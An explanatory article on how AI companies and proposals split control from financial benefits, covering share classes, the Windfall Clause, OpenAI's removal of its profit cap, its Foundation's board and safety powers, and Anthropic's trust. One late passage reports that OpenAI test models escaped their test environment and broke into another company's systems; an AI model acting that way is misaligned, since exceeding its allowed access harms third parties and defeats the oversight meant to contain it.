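# Builder control and shared benefits: how AI companies and governments propose to split them

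## What does it mean to separate control of AI from its benefits?

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and their leaders decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge. Several proposals would leave those decisions largely with those leaders but spread the money more widely. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, once promised its nonprofit parent all profits above a cap, but the parent now owns ordinary stock instead. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lets a trust of outsiders choose most of its board and has put shares into a fund for public benefit. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI firms would commit in advance to giving away a rising share of extremely large profits. Other proposals call for a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund that spends its returns on citizens or pays the returns to them directly. Such a payment would be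 an AI dividend if the money came from AI companies.

All of these proposals separate control rights from economic rights, which ordinary ownership combines. Control rights are the power to decide what a company does, including choosing its directors and deciding matters that contracts leave open. Economic rights are claims on the company's profits or value, with or without a vote.

### Splitting a share of stock

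An ordinary share gives its holder some control of a company and some of its benefits. The Delaware judge Laster (2023), in *Colon v. Bumble, Inc.*, described a share as a "bundle of rights". The holder can vote for directors, collect dividends when the board declares them, and take a proportionate part of whatever remains after creditors are paid if the company closes. The holder can also sell the share and sue.

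A company's founding charter can change which rights come with its stock. The Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows a corporation to issue several classes of stock, each with its own claim on profits and with full, limited or no voting power. But at least one class must be able to vote so that someone can elect the directors. Laster noted that no charter can take away a stockholder's right to inspect the company's books or to sue over a breach of the duty of loyalty.

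The familiar way to separate control from benefits is to give all shares equal economic rights but unequal votes. If founders get ten votes a share and the public gets one, founders who own 10 of 100 shares cast 100 votes against the public's 90. If the company then sells more stock with no votes, the founders can keep control however little of the company they own. Unequal voting rights have become common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Over the previous four and a half decades, the figure was about 10%.

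A share can also carry votes but no economic rights. Bumble, a dating-app company, issued two such shares, one to its founder and one to the investment firm Blackstone. Both holders still had an interest in its profits because they owned a stake in the business through a partnership. Similarly, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single founders' share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and no economic rights, but the founders also own ordinary stock, which has both. The terms of one share class are therefore a poor guide to a holder's control and benefits, which depend on everything that person or firm owns.

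A more thorough split puts the votes and the money in different institutions, as the clothing company Patagonia did in 2022. According to its *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose”* (2022), the founding family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust, whose trustees pursue a stated aim instead of serving named beneficiaries. The other 98%, all nonvoting, went to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. The family gave up its stock but kept a good deal of influence, because it still sits on the board and guides both the trust and the nonprofit's giving.

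OpenAI's for-profit company has a nonprofit parent, which has no shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time. It also owns part of the company's equity, so it has both control and a share of the financial benefits.

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. PBC status doesn't change who holds the votes or receives the profits. It also gives the intended beneficiaries very little to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the public purpose doesn't create any duty from directors to those people, and only stockholders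 can sue over the balancing. To do so, they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

Purpose trusts have a similar gap. Someone has to be able to enforce the trust, and its terms can name that person. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, a 2025 law, an outsider asking a court to appoint an enforcer ordinarily needs more than a "general public interest" in the trust's purpose. A company can therefore name humanity as its purpose without giving any particular person a legal claim.

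### Why the power to decide matters

The modern distinction between ownership and control goes back to Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* in 1932. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) credits them with the first systematic evidence of how far the two had separated in large American companies. Shareholders had the claim on profits, but the decisions were made by managers, who often owned at most a percent or two of the stock. Adam Smith had complained in 1776 that directors would not guard other people's money as closely as their own.

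Berle and Means worried mainly that managers would take the profits for themselves. Ma and Shleifer explain why this is harder to prevent than ordinary waste. A manager who spends a company dollar on a nicer office may get only a few cents' worth of enjoyment from it, so even a small stake in the profits deters the spending. But a manager who pockets the dollar gains all of it, so a small stake isn't enough. Berle and Means thought only the law could stop managers from doing that.

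Nobody can write a contract that settles in advance what managers must do in every circumstance, so it matters who is in charge. Grossman and Hart (1986) start from this point in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define owning something as holding the residual rights over it. Suppose a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies, the book sells well, and the contract doesn't provide for a second print run. Whoever owns the press decides whether there will be one.

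Gaps in a contract can be expensive. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter a great deal to the plant, but the contract doesn't cover it. The mine's owner can supply high-ash coal or demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because transporting coal from anywhere else would cost the plant too much. The plant's owner could have protected against this by buying the mine, which would have given them control over the ash decision and every other decision that nobody had foreseen.

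A company's stockholders collectively delegate these leftover decisions to a board, which is why the right to choose directors matters much more than a vote on any single question.

The same theory allows firms to share money without sharing control. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, point out that residual control and a right to the profits often go together but "do not have to". A firm that wants part of another firm's profits can get it by contract if an outsider, such as a court, can verify those profits. It needs to buy the other firm only if it wants to make that firm's decisions.

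The value of such a contract depends on who makes the decisions. Hart gives the example of a coal mine that offers an investor a share of future profits and nothing else. The manager could raise her own salary or reinvest the earnings instead of paying them out, and the contract probably wouldn't forbid either.

Suppose an AI company has promised the public a tenth of its profits. If it has revenue of $100 billion and costs of $60 billion, the public gets $4 billion. If the directors spend another $35 billion on research, the public gets only $0.5 billion, and the company has still kept its promise. The directors may be right, since the research could pay off later, but the public has no part in deciding whether to wait. Patagonia's nonprofit is in the same position. It receives whatever profit the company does not reinvest, while a separate trust elects the board.

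Investors pay a lot for economic rights that carry almost no control. When Anthropic (2026) closed its initial public offering in November, buyers had taken 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in all, although the company had warned them that their votes would generally not affect any outcome. Such investors have also done reasonably well overall. Lichtenberg reports that, in Ritter's data, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

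This is some evidence that people without control don't always lose out, but it probably doesn't carry over to the general public. Founders who can insist on extra votes may simply have the most promising companies. Their outside shareholders also have protections that a promise to the public can lack. They can sell their shares or sue, and they usually have the same kind of economic rights as the founders, so a founder who withholds a dividend goes without one too. A fund that owns ordinary stock has that last protection, but people who are only due a donation from the company don't.

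There is also an economic case for leaving control with the builders, meaning the founders, staff and investors whose work and capital produce an AI system. Hart and Moore illustrate it with a chef, a skipper and a rich passenger on a yacht. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to the passenger, but the skill is useless anywhere else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both of them. An even three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the training cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef splits the value only with the passenger, gets 120 and learns the cuisine. The result is the same if the passenger owns the yacht. Control affects whether people do the work, because someone without it has reason to fear that others will take the proceeds.

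Applied to AI, the argument would be that founders and investors put in less if outsiders can later overrule them. That seems plausible, but the model can't be used to estimate how much less, or how much of the profit a company could give away before its builders lost interest. Hart and Moore rule out profit-sharing agreements by assumption, to isolate the effect of ownership. They also count only the gains of the people in the bargain, so if the yacht damages a reef, the calculation leaves out the losses of people who fish there.

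### Two claims on the gains

People disagree about what the builders are owed, as well as about efficiency. Suppose five siblings inherit a field. One plants apple trees on it and tends them for ten years while the others live elsewhere. When the trees bear fruit, she says most of the apples should be hers, because without her there would be none. She is making a contribution claim, which holds that those who did more to create something are owed more of it. Her brother replies that each of the five should get the same. He is making an equal claim, which holds that each person is owed the same share or the same say, whatever they contributed.

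The two claims conflict over who gets the apples, and they can also conflict over who manages the field. The sister may think her ten years of work entitle her to decide when to prune and whether to replant, while her brother may want five equal votes on those decisions.

A natural compromise is for the sister to run the orchard and for everyone to get a crate each autumn. The equivalent for AI is that the builders decide and everyone is paid. This recognises the builders' contribution mainly by leaving them in control, though in practice they would also keep much of the money. It recognises equality through payments, but does not address people's equal claim to a say. Whether money can make up for that is a question of justice that the economics above does not settle.

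An agreement to share AI's benefits while builders keep control doesn't settle how much they must share. A company could keep nine-tenths of the gains and divide the rest equally, and everyone would benefit, though perhaps very little. A proposal therefore has to specify what portion of the gains is shared as well as how to divide it.

### Who decides and who gains

The table starts with an ordinary company for comparison. The other arrangements all differ from ordinary ownership in some way, but only some leave decisions to the builders while paying everyone.

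| Arrangement | Who decides | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company, one share class | Shareholders, by number of shares, through the board | Shareholders, by number of shares |
| Company with unequal votes | Usually the founders | All shareholders, by number of shares |
| OpenAI under its former profit cap | The nonprofit parent | Investors up to the cap, then the nonprofit |
| OpenAI now | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors | All shareholders, including the Foundation |
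| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees elect most of the board; the founders have a majority of most other stockholder votes | Shareholders; the trust has no economic rights |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nobody new, since its shares have no ordinary vote | The causes that the fund supports |
| Windfall Clause | The firm's existing directors and shareholders | Recipients of the donations, if profits are large enough |
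| Public wealth fund | The companies' existing controllers, unless the fund votes its shares | Citizens, through public spending or an AI dividend |

The Windfall Clause is the purest example of sharing money without sharing control. A firm that signed it would keep the same board and voting shareholders, but would owe part of its profits to others if they grew large enough.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is close to the reverse. Its trustees have no financial stake, and they elect a majority of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a purpose trust with the same mission as the company. It pays the public nothing, so any benefit to people at large comes through the decisions of the directors the trustees choose, for example about safety. The trustees' control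 is also incomplete. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

OpenAI's arrangement gives one nonprofit both a share of the equity and the power to appoint the company's board. In principle, this avoids the investor's problem in Hart's example, because the nonprofit can replace the people who decide how much money to pay out. But the public has no vote in the nonprofit, and nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when OpenAI adopted the structure in October 2025.

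A public wealth fund could share the benefits of AI with or without sharing control. If it held nonvoting stock or agreed not to vote, citizens would be passive investors. If it held voting stock and used its votes, the builders would give up some control of AI companies, as well as money, to the government or whoever managed the fund.

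## What became of OpenAI's promise to cap investors' profits?

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) announced it in *OpenAI LP* as a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees would receive returns up to a cap and the nonprofit would own everything above it.

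OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. As TechCrunch explained, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion. If the investment's share of the profits came to $600 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it came to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. If it came to $100 billion, the nonprofit would get 99% of it.

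Very few investments return 100 times their cost, so this cap offered the public little unless OpenAI became enormously valuable. Its leaders thought that was a real possibility. They were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, and expected that success would generate "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and staff.

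### The arithmetic of the cap

Let C be the most that all investors and employees together could receive under their caps, and let V be the total value that the company produces for its owners. The nonprofit then receives

max(0, V − C).

The nonprofit gets nothing until V reaches C, and every dollar beyond that. Its share of the total is then 1 − C/V, which approaches 100% as V grows. It gets half if V is twice C and 90% if V is ten times C.

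The formula is slightly too simple, because investors had different caps. Some would have reached theirs before others, so the nonprofit could have begun receiving money before V reached C. This makes no difference when V is very large, since every investor would have reached their cap.

The size of the cap is hard to determine because OpenAI negotiated it separately with each investor. In 2019 the company said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which became OpenAI's largest backer, was not part of the 100-times round. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects the few details that became public later. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap was in "single digits now", apparently referring to new investments. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025,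 a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared.

If those press reports were right, the promise had already become much weaker. A cap that grows by 20% a year doubles in under four years and is about six times as high after ten. The nonprofit's share would have grown only if OpenAI's value rose faster than the cap.

Some evidence about Microsoft's terms came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises* describes a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president projected a return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment. That is about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's remark about single digits, though the projected return may differ from the cap.

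### Why OpenAI removed the cap

OpenAI's main reason for removing the cap was that it needed to raise more money. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, its board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), argued that a recapitalization would let the company raise the capital its mission required by replacing capped profit interests with ordinary equity in a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit's resources would then grow along with the company.

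A low cap would put investors off because it limits their gains without reducing their losses. Suppose an investment has a one-in-ten chance of returning 20 times the money and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the average return is twice the money. With a cap of six times, the average return is only 0.6 times the money, so the investor should expect a loss.

Altman also thought the industry had changed. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes his May 2025 letter, in which he wrote that the old structure made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". He presumably meant that a company with serious rivals has to compete for investors' money and can't dictate terms to them. Obsolete adds that investors in the two most recent funding rounds had reportedly gained the right to demand $26.6 billion back, plus interest,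 if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines.

When the deal closed, OpenAI also presented it as good for the nonprofit. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, the nonprofit would have had to wait until investors had received their full returns, which might have taken many years or never happened.

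### What replaced it

The recapitalization took effect on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them own the same kind of ordinary stock, with no cap on returns.

Microsoft's stake was worth $135 billion on the first day of the new structure, already more than the $92 billion return its president had projected in 2023. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that Microsoft will also reportedly keep receiving about 20% of OpenAI's revenue until a panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has built AGI. JBizNews cites a report by The Information that these payments stop at $38 billion. OpenAI owes them even if it makes no profit, so they leave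 less for all shareholders, including the Foundation.

The Foundation's 26% stake can shrink, because whenever OpenAI sells new shares to raise money, existing holders own a smaller part of a company that has more cash. The stake has probably shrunk already. By May 2026, private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to Quartz (2026), which would make a 26% stake worth more than $221 billion. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion.

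The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to acquire shares at a price set in advance. According to OpenAI, the warrant pays out only if the share price is more than ten times its starting level when the warrant expires after 15 years, around October 2040. The further the price is above ten times the starting level, the more shares the Foundation gets. A tenfold rise would require growth of about 16.6% a year for 15 years. The company would then be worth $5 trillion if it had issued no new stock, and more if it had.

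Whether the Foundation gets extra shares could depend on when the share price is measured. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) described the trigger for those shares as a tenfold rise within 15 years. On that reading, the Foundation would get extra shares if the price reached 12 times its starting level in 2035 and fell back to eight times by 2040, but on OpenAI's own description it would get none.

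OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, but its latest tax filing gives an idea of the warrant's value. The Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report on the filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are probably the warrant, in which case the Foundation valued it at about a fifth of what its equity was worth.

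### Comparing the old deal with the new one

Leaving aside the warrant and any dilution, the Foundation now gets 26% of V. Under the cap, it would have got V − C once V passed C. The new deal therefore gives the Foundation more if V is below C/0.74, or about 1.35 times C, and less if V is above that.

The table shows what the nonprofit would receive at several values of V, in billions of dollars. The $272 billion figure for C comes from a published estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine. The other two values of C are assumptions to show what happens if Levine's estimate is too low.

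| Company's total value (V) | Old cap, C = 272 | Old cap, C = 500 | Old cap, C = 1,000 | New deal, 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| 500 | 228 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 728 | 500 | 0 | 260 |
| 2,000 | 1,728 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 520 |
| 5,000 | 4,728 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 9,728 | 9,500 | 9,000 | 2,600 plus warrant |
| Value above which the cap pays more | 368 | 676 | 1,351 | |

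If OpenAI is worth around $500 billion, roughly what investors valued it at when the deal was made, then whether the nonprofit would have received more under the cap depends entirely on C. If OpenAI is worth $5 trillion, the value of C hardly matters, because the nonprofit would have received at least three times as much under the cap as under the deal.

The warrant is unlikely to close that gap. If the company ends up worth $10 trillion and C was $1 trillion, the old cap would have given the nonprofit 90%. To reach 90% now, the Foundation would need 640 new shares for every 100 that already exist. OpenAI could in principle have granted a warrant that large, but its other investors would have had little reason to accept it.

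Nobody knew in October 2025 what V would be, so a fair price for the nonprofit's old claim depended on how uncertain the company's future was. For example, if C is $500 billion, the old claim could have very different values at three companies that are each worth $500 billion on average. If the first company is certain to end up at that value, the claim is worthless. If the second has an even chance of ending up at $200 billion or $800 billion, the claim is worth $150 billion on average. If the third has a 90% chance of ending up at $100 billion and a 10% chance of $4.1 trillion, the claim is worth $360 billion on average. The 26% stake is worth $130 billion on average in all three cases.

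This is awkward for OpenAI because its founders had always described it as the third kind of company. The closer AGI comes to being worth what they predicted, the more the nonprofit gave up.

### Was it a fair exchange?

The harshest critic has been Mowshowitz (2025), who estimates in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and plausibly more than $500 billion. Losses that large don't depend on fantastic profits. With Levine's estimate of C, the nonprofit is $250 billion worse off if OpenAI ends up worth about $705 billion, and $500 billion worse off at about $1.04 trillion. But Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low, and with a higher C, OpenAI would have to be worth more for the nonprofit to lose that much. In an earlier post, which Transformer cites, he argued that a fair deal would have left the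 nonprofit with over half of the company.

Mowshowitz also rejects the argument that OpenAI had to remove the caps to raise money. He grants that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but says OpenAI could have given them those and kept the caps on earlier investments. Instead, Microsoft and other early backers gained a great deal of value without investing more. He doesn't think the threat of refunds was serious either, because investors who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion were unlikely to ask for their money back when the company was worth $500 billion.

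I find no published reply from OpenAI to this point.

Existing investors may have had to consent to any new structure, which would have let them hold out for better terms. That would explain why OpenAI removed the caps, but it isn't a reason to think the nonprofit got full value for giving them up.

Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement is more measured. It calls the outcome much better than an earlier plan, which would reportedly have given the nonprofit about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company. But the group mainly compares the deal with what the nonprofit already had: the right to all profits above the caps and, according to 2023 reporting, about 2% of the equity. It would consider the exchange fair if the stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of those rights, based on the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. The group thinks this is unlikely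 and says the deal is otherwise a loss for the public. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI has published neither the caps nor the size of the warrant.

The group also worries that the warrant encourages the Foundation to hurry, since it gains if the share price is very high by a fixed date. The old cap had no deadline, but it had a similar flaw, because the nonprofit received nothing from it unless profits were enormous.

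OpenAI defends the deal partly by pointing to how it was approved. It says that the nonprofit's directors had independent financial advisers and that the board approved the terms unanimously. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year and then agreed not to object. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that both found the nonprofit's compensation adequate. According to his summary of the California agreement, however, OpenAI's board vouched for the deal's fairness, and the attorney general relied on that assurance. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a fair price than a published valuation would be.

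A better argument for OpenAI is that removing the cap may have made the company more valuable. If OpenAI had stayed at $500 billion with the cap in place, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth $228 billion on Levine's estimate of C. An undiluted 26% stake is worth that much once the company reaches $877 billion, and OpenAI was close to that by May 2026. But if OpenAI would have reached $850 billion even with the cap, the old claim would have been worth $578 billion, and the Foundation has lost more than half of that. No one knows how much of the growth depended on removing the cap, and part of the higher valuation is cash from new investors.

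Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk sought up to $134 billion for the nonprofit and a court order reversing the conversion. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### What the Foundation has done with the money

The recapitalization made the nonprofit very rich on paper. According to its 2024 tax filing, the OpenAI Foundation had net assets of about $14 million at the end of that year. A year later it had about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets.

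Taylor announced that the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health, including the search for cures, and to "AI resilience". By this he means practical defences against the risks of AI, much as cybersecurity protects internet users. OpenAI set no deadline for the Foundation to spend the money.

The Foundation has so far spent a small part of it. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. In March 2026 it hired its first full-time staff and announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. It seems to be keeping to that plan. In December, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (Jinrongjie, 2026) reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

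The grants include more than $125 million for scientific datasets that medical researchers can use freely. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced this funding in September in *Public Data for Health*. One recipient is building open data for predicting how the body absorbs new drugs. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that are sharing $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. The Rockefeller Foundation has joined the OpenAI Foundation in a $50 million programme to help cities improve public services with AI.

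In its 2026 report, Not For Private Gain approves of the OpenAI Foundation's causes but objects to how slowly it is spending. Spending $1 billion a year would use about 0.5% of the Foundation's nearly $200 billion in assets, while American law requires private foundations to pay out around 5% a year. That rule would require the Foundation to spend about $10 billion a year, but it doesn't apply because the Foundation is not legally a private foundation. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion it has already promised.

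The Foundation has reasons to spend slowly. A new organisation can't give away $10 billion well with a handful of staff, and most of its wealth is in shares that it would have to sell. Waiting has also left it with more to give, since its stake rose in value by about half in the first 11 months. But OpenAI justified the exchange by saying the nonprofit would have money to use before AGI arrived, and Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, the Foundation will have spent well under 1% of its wealth by then.

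The group is also concerned that the Foundation's grants may replace spending by OpenAI itself. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have paid for their partnerships with company funds. If OpenAI would otherwise have done the same, the Foundation's grant saved the company money and gave the public nothing extra.

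## Does OpenAI's nonprofit control the company?

OpenAI's nonprofit has formally controlled the business since 2019. Its board used that control on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision without the other two, Altman and the board's chair, Greg Brockman. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, the company's largest backer, found out only shortly before the public did.

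Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an outside law firm concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

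The board backed down because the staff could leave and continue their work elsewhere, not because a court had overruled it or anyone had outvoted it. In Hart and Moore's example, whoever owns the yacht has power over the chef because the chef's skill is useless anywhere else. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, could use their skills just as well at Microsoft, which had plenty of computing power and already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. If they had left, the nonprofit would have kept control of a company with few people in it.

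A nonprofit board might still be able to remove the head of an AI company. OpenAI's directors gave staff and investors little explanation and named two interim chief executives in three days. They might have kept more support with a successor ready and a specific reason they could state publicly. But any later board considering dismissing a popular chief executive has to take into account that it could lose the staff too.

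### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would have been very rich but would have had no special power over the company.

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control and announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. It was unclear what control would mean, however. Critics at Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general that the nonprofit had full management control of the existing company. The directors of a new public benefit corporation (PBC), by contrast, would by default have no duty to put the charitable mission ahead of investors' interests.

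The final terms partly meet that objection. The California Attorney General (2025) set them out in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, signed the day before the recapitalization took effect. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement with nearly identical terms.

### The Foundation's special shares

The OpenAI Foundation's control comes from a share class called Class N, which only the Foundation holds. Class N gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to:

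- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission in its charter
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that can vote for directors, with some exceptions for a class called Class B
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

Investors therefore can't take over the board by buying shares or voting through a new charter, but they may have some power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that the Foundation has the only right to appoint directors but not the only right to dismiss them. If other stockholders did remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

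The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares, and under the agreement its own board makes that decision. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The consent rights therefore protect well against outside investors, but they do much less to stop the directors from ending nonprofit control.

This is a question of entrenchment, or how hard it is for those in control to change a rule. The agreement relies mainly on delay. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material reduction in Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice doesn't count until it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. But the agreement has no provision letting the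 attorney general veto these changes. To stop one, the attorney general would have to either persuade the Foundation not to consent or go to court.

### The power to halt a release

On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. On other issues, they balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others affected by the company, as directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) usually do.

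Suppose a new model is ready, and a three-month delay for more safety tests would cost the company $2 billion. The directors may not count the $2 billion as a loss to stockholders when deciding whether to delay. They can weigh revenue as usual when deciding whether to show advertisements to ChatGPT's users.

The distinction is blurred because a director can argue that revenue serves the mission. OpenAI says its structure ensures that "the company's mission and commercial success advance together". A director who believes this could vote against the delay, arguing that a poorer OpenAI would have less influence over how AGI turns out. It would be hard to show that the director was really thinking about the stock price.

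The wording of the mission is another problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, faults OpenAI for removing the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring. The directors must therefore judge safety questions by a mission that doesn't mention safety, though its goal of benefiting humanity would still rule out an AI system that caused a catastrophe.

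The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds. The company and the Foundation agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.

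Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He can't be a director of the company, so he doesn't owe its stockholders anything, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.

These powers cover a good deal, but outsiders can't tell exactly how much because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. A decision to release a dangerous model clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the committee could stop OpenAI from training such a model, using it internally or selling it to an army. The Foundation can also change the committee's authority if it tells the attorney general in advance.

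The committee also has a financial reason to hesitate, because nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI stock. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, so if halting a release cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the Foundation would lose $26 billion on paper, slightly more than the $25 billion it has promised to give away. OpenAI regards this link between the Foundation's wealth and the company's growth as an advantage. It probably is one for grantmaking, but most people would worry about a regulator that owned a quarter of the company it regulated.

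### Who can enforce the terms

California's attorney general can take the Foundation to court in San Francisco for breaking the agreement. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the information OpenAI provided was accurate and complete, so the attorney general might be able to reopen the matter if it was not. Delaware's attorney general also supervises the nonprofit, because it is a Delaware corporation.

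The Foundation can enforce its own rights against the company by refusing consent, replacing directors or insisting on the committee's contract. But it is unlikely to do so if all the directors who sit on both boards agree with what the company is doing.

Members of the public have no comparable right. They can complain to the attorneys general, but these are elected officials with many other cases who can decide not to sue. Members of the public also can't stop an attorney general from agreeing with OpenAI to weaken or end the terms.

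Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. If he had won, a court might have reversed the restructuring at the request of a private donor. The jury found for OpenAI, so the Foundation's control stayed as the attorneys general had negotiated it. Musk said he would appeal.

### The committee's record

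*Musk v. Altman* also produced some of the best public evidence about the Safety and Security Committee, because Kolter had to testify under oath. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody at the company had pushed back.

The committee does use its powers, and the company has complied, but Kolter's testimony doesn't establish how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. Some delays may have happened before the restructuring, since the committee's current authority dates from September 2024. The lack of resistance could mean the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much. In 2023 the board discovered the limits of its power only when it did something that staff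 and investors strongly opposed.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models and, if so, what the committee did. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general is also investigating the incident.

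OpenAI slowed some training in August, when it found that its next model might have what it calls "critical" cyber capabilities. This set back the company's work, and it suggests that OpenAI's safety policies affect what it does. It is evidence of nonprofit control only if the committee had a part in the decision, and OpenAI has not made clear whether it did. As of September 2026, the company's main safety policy dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

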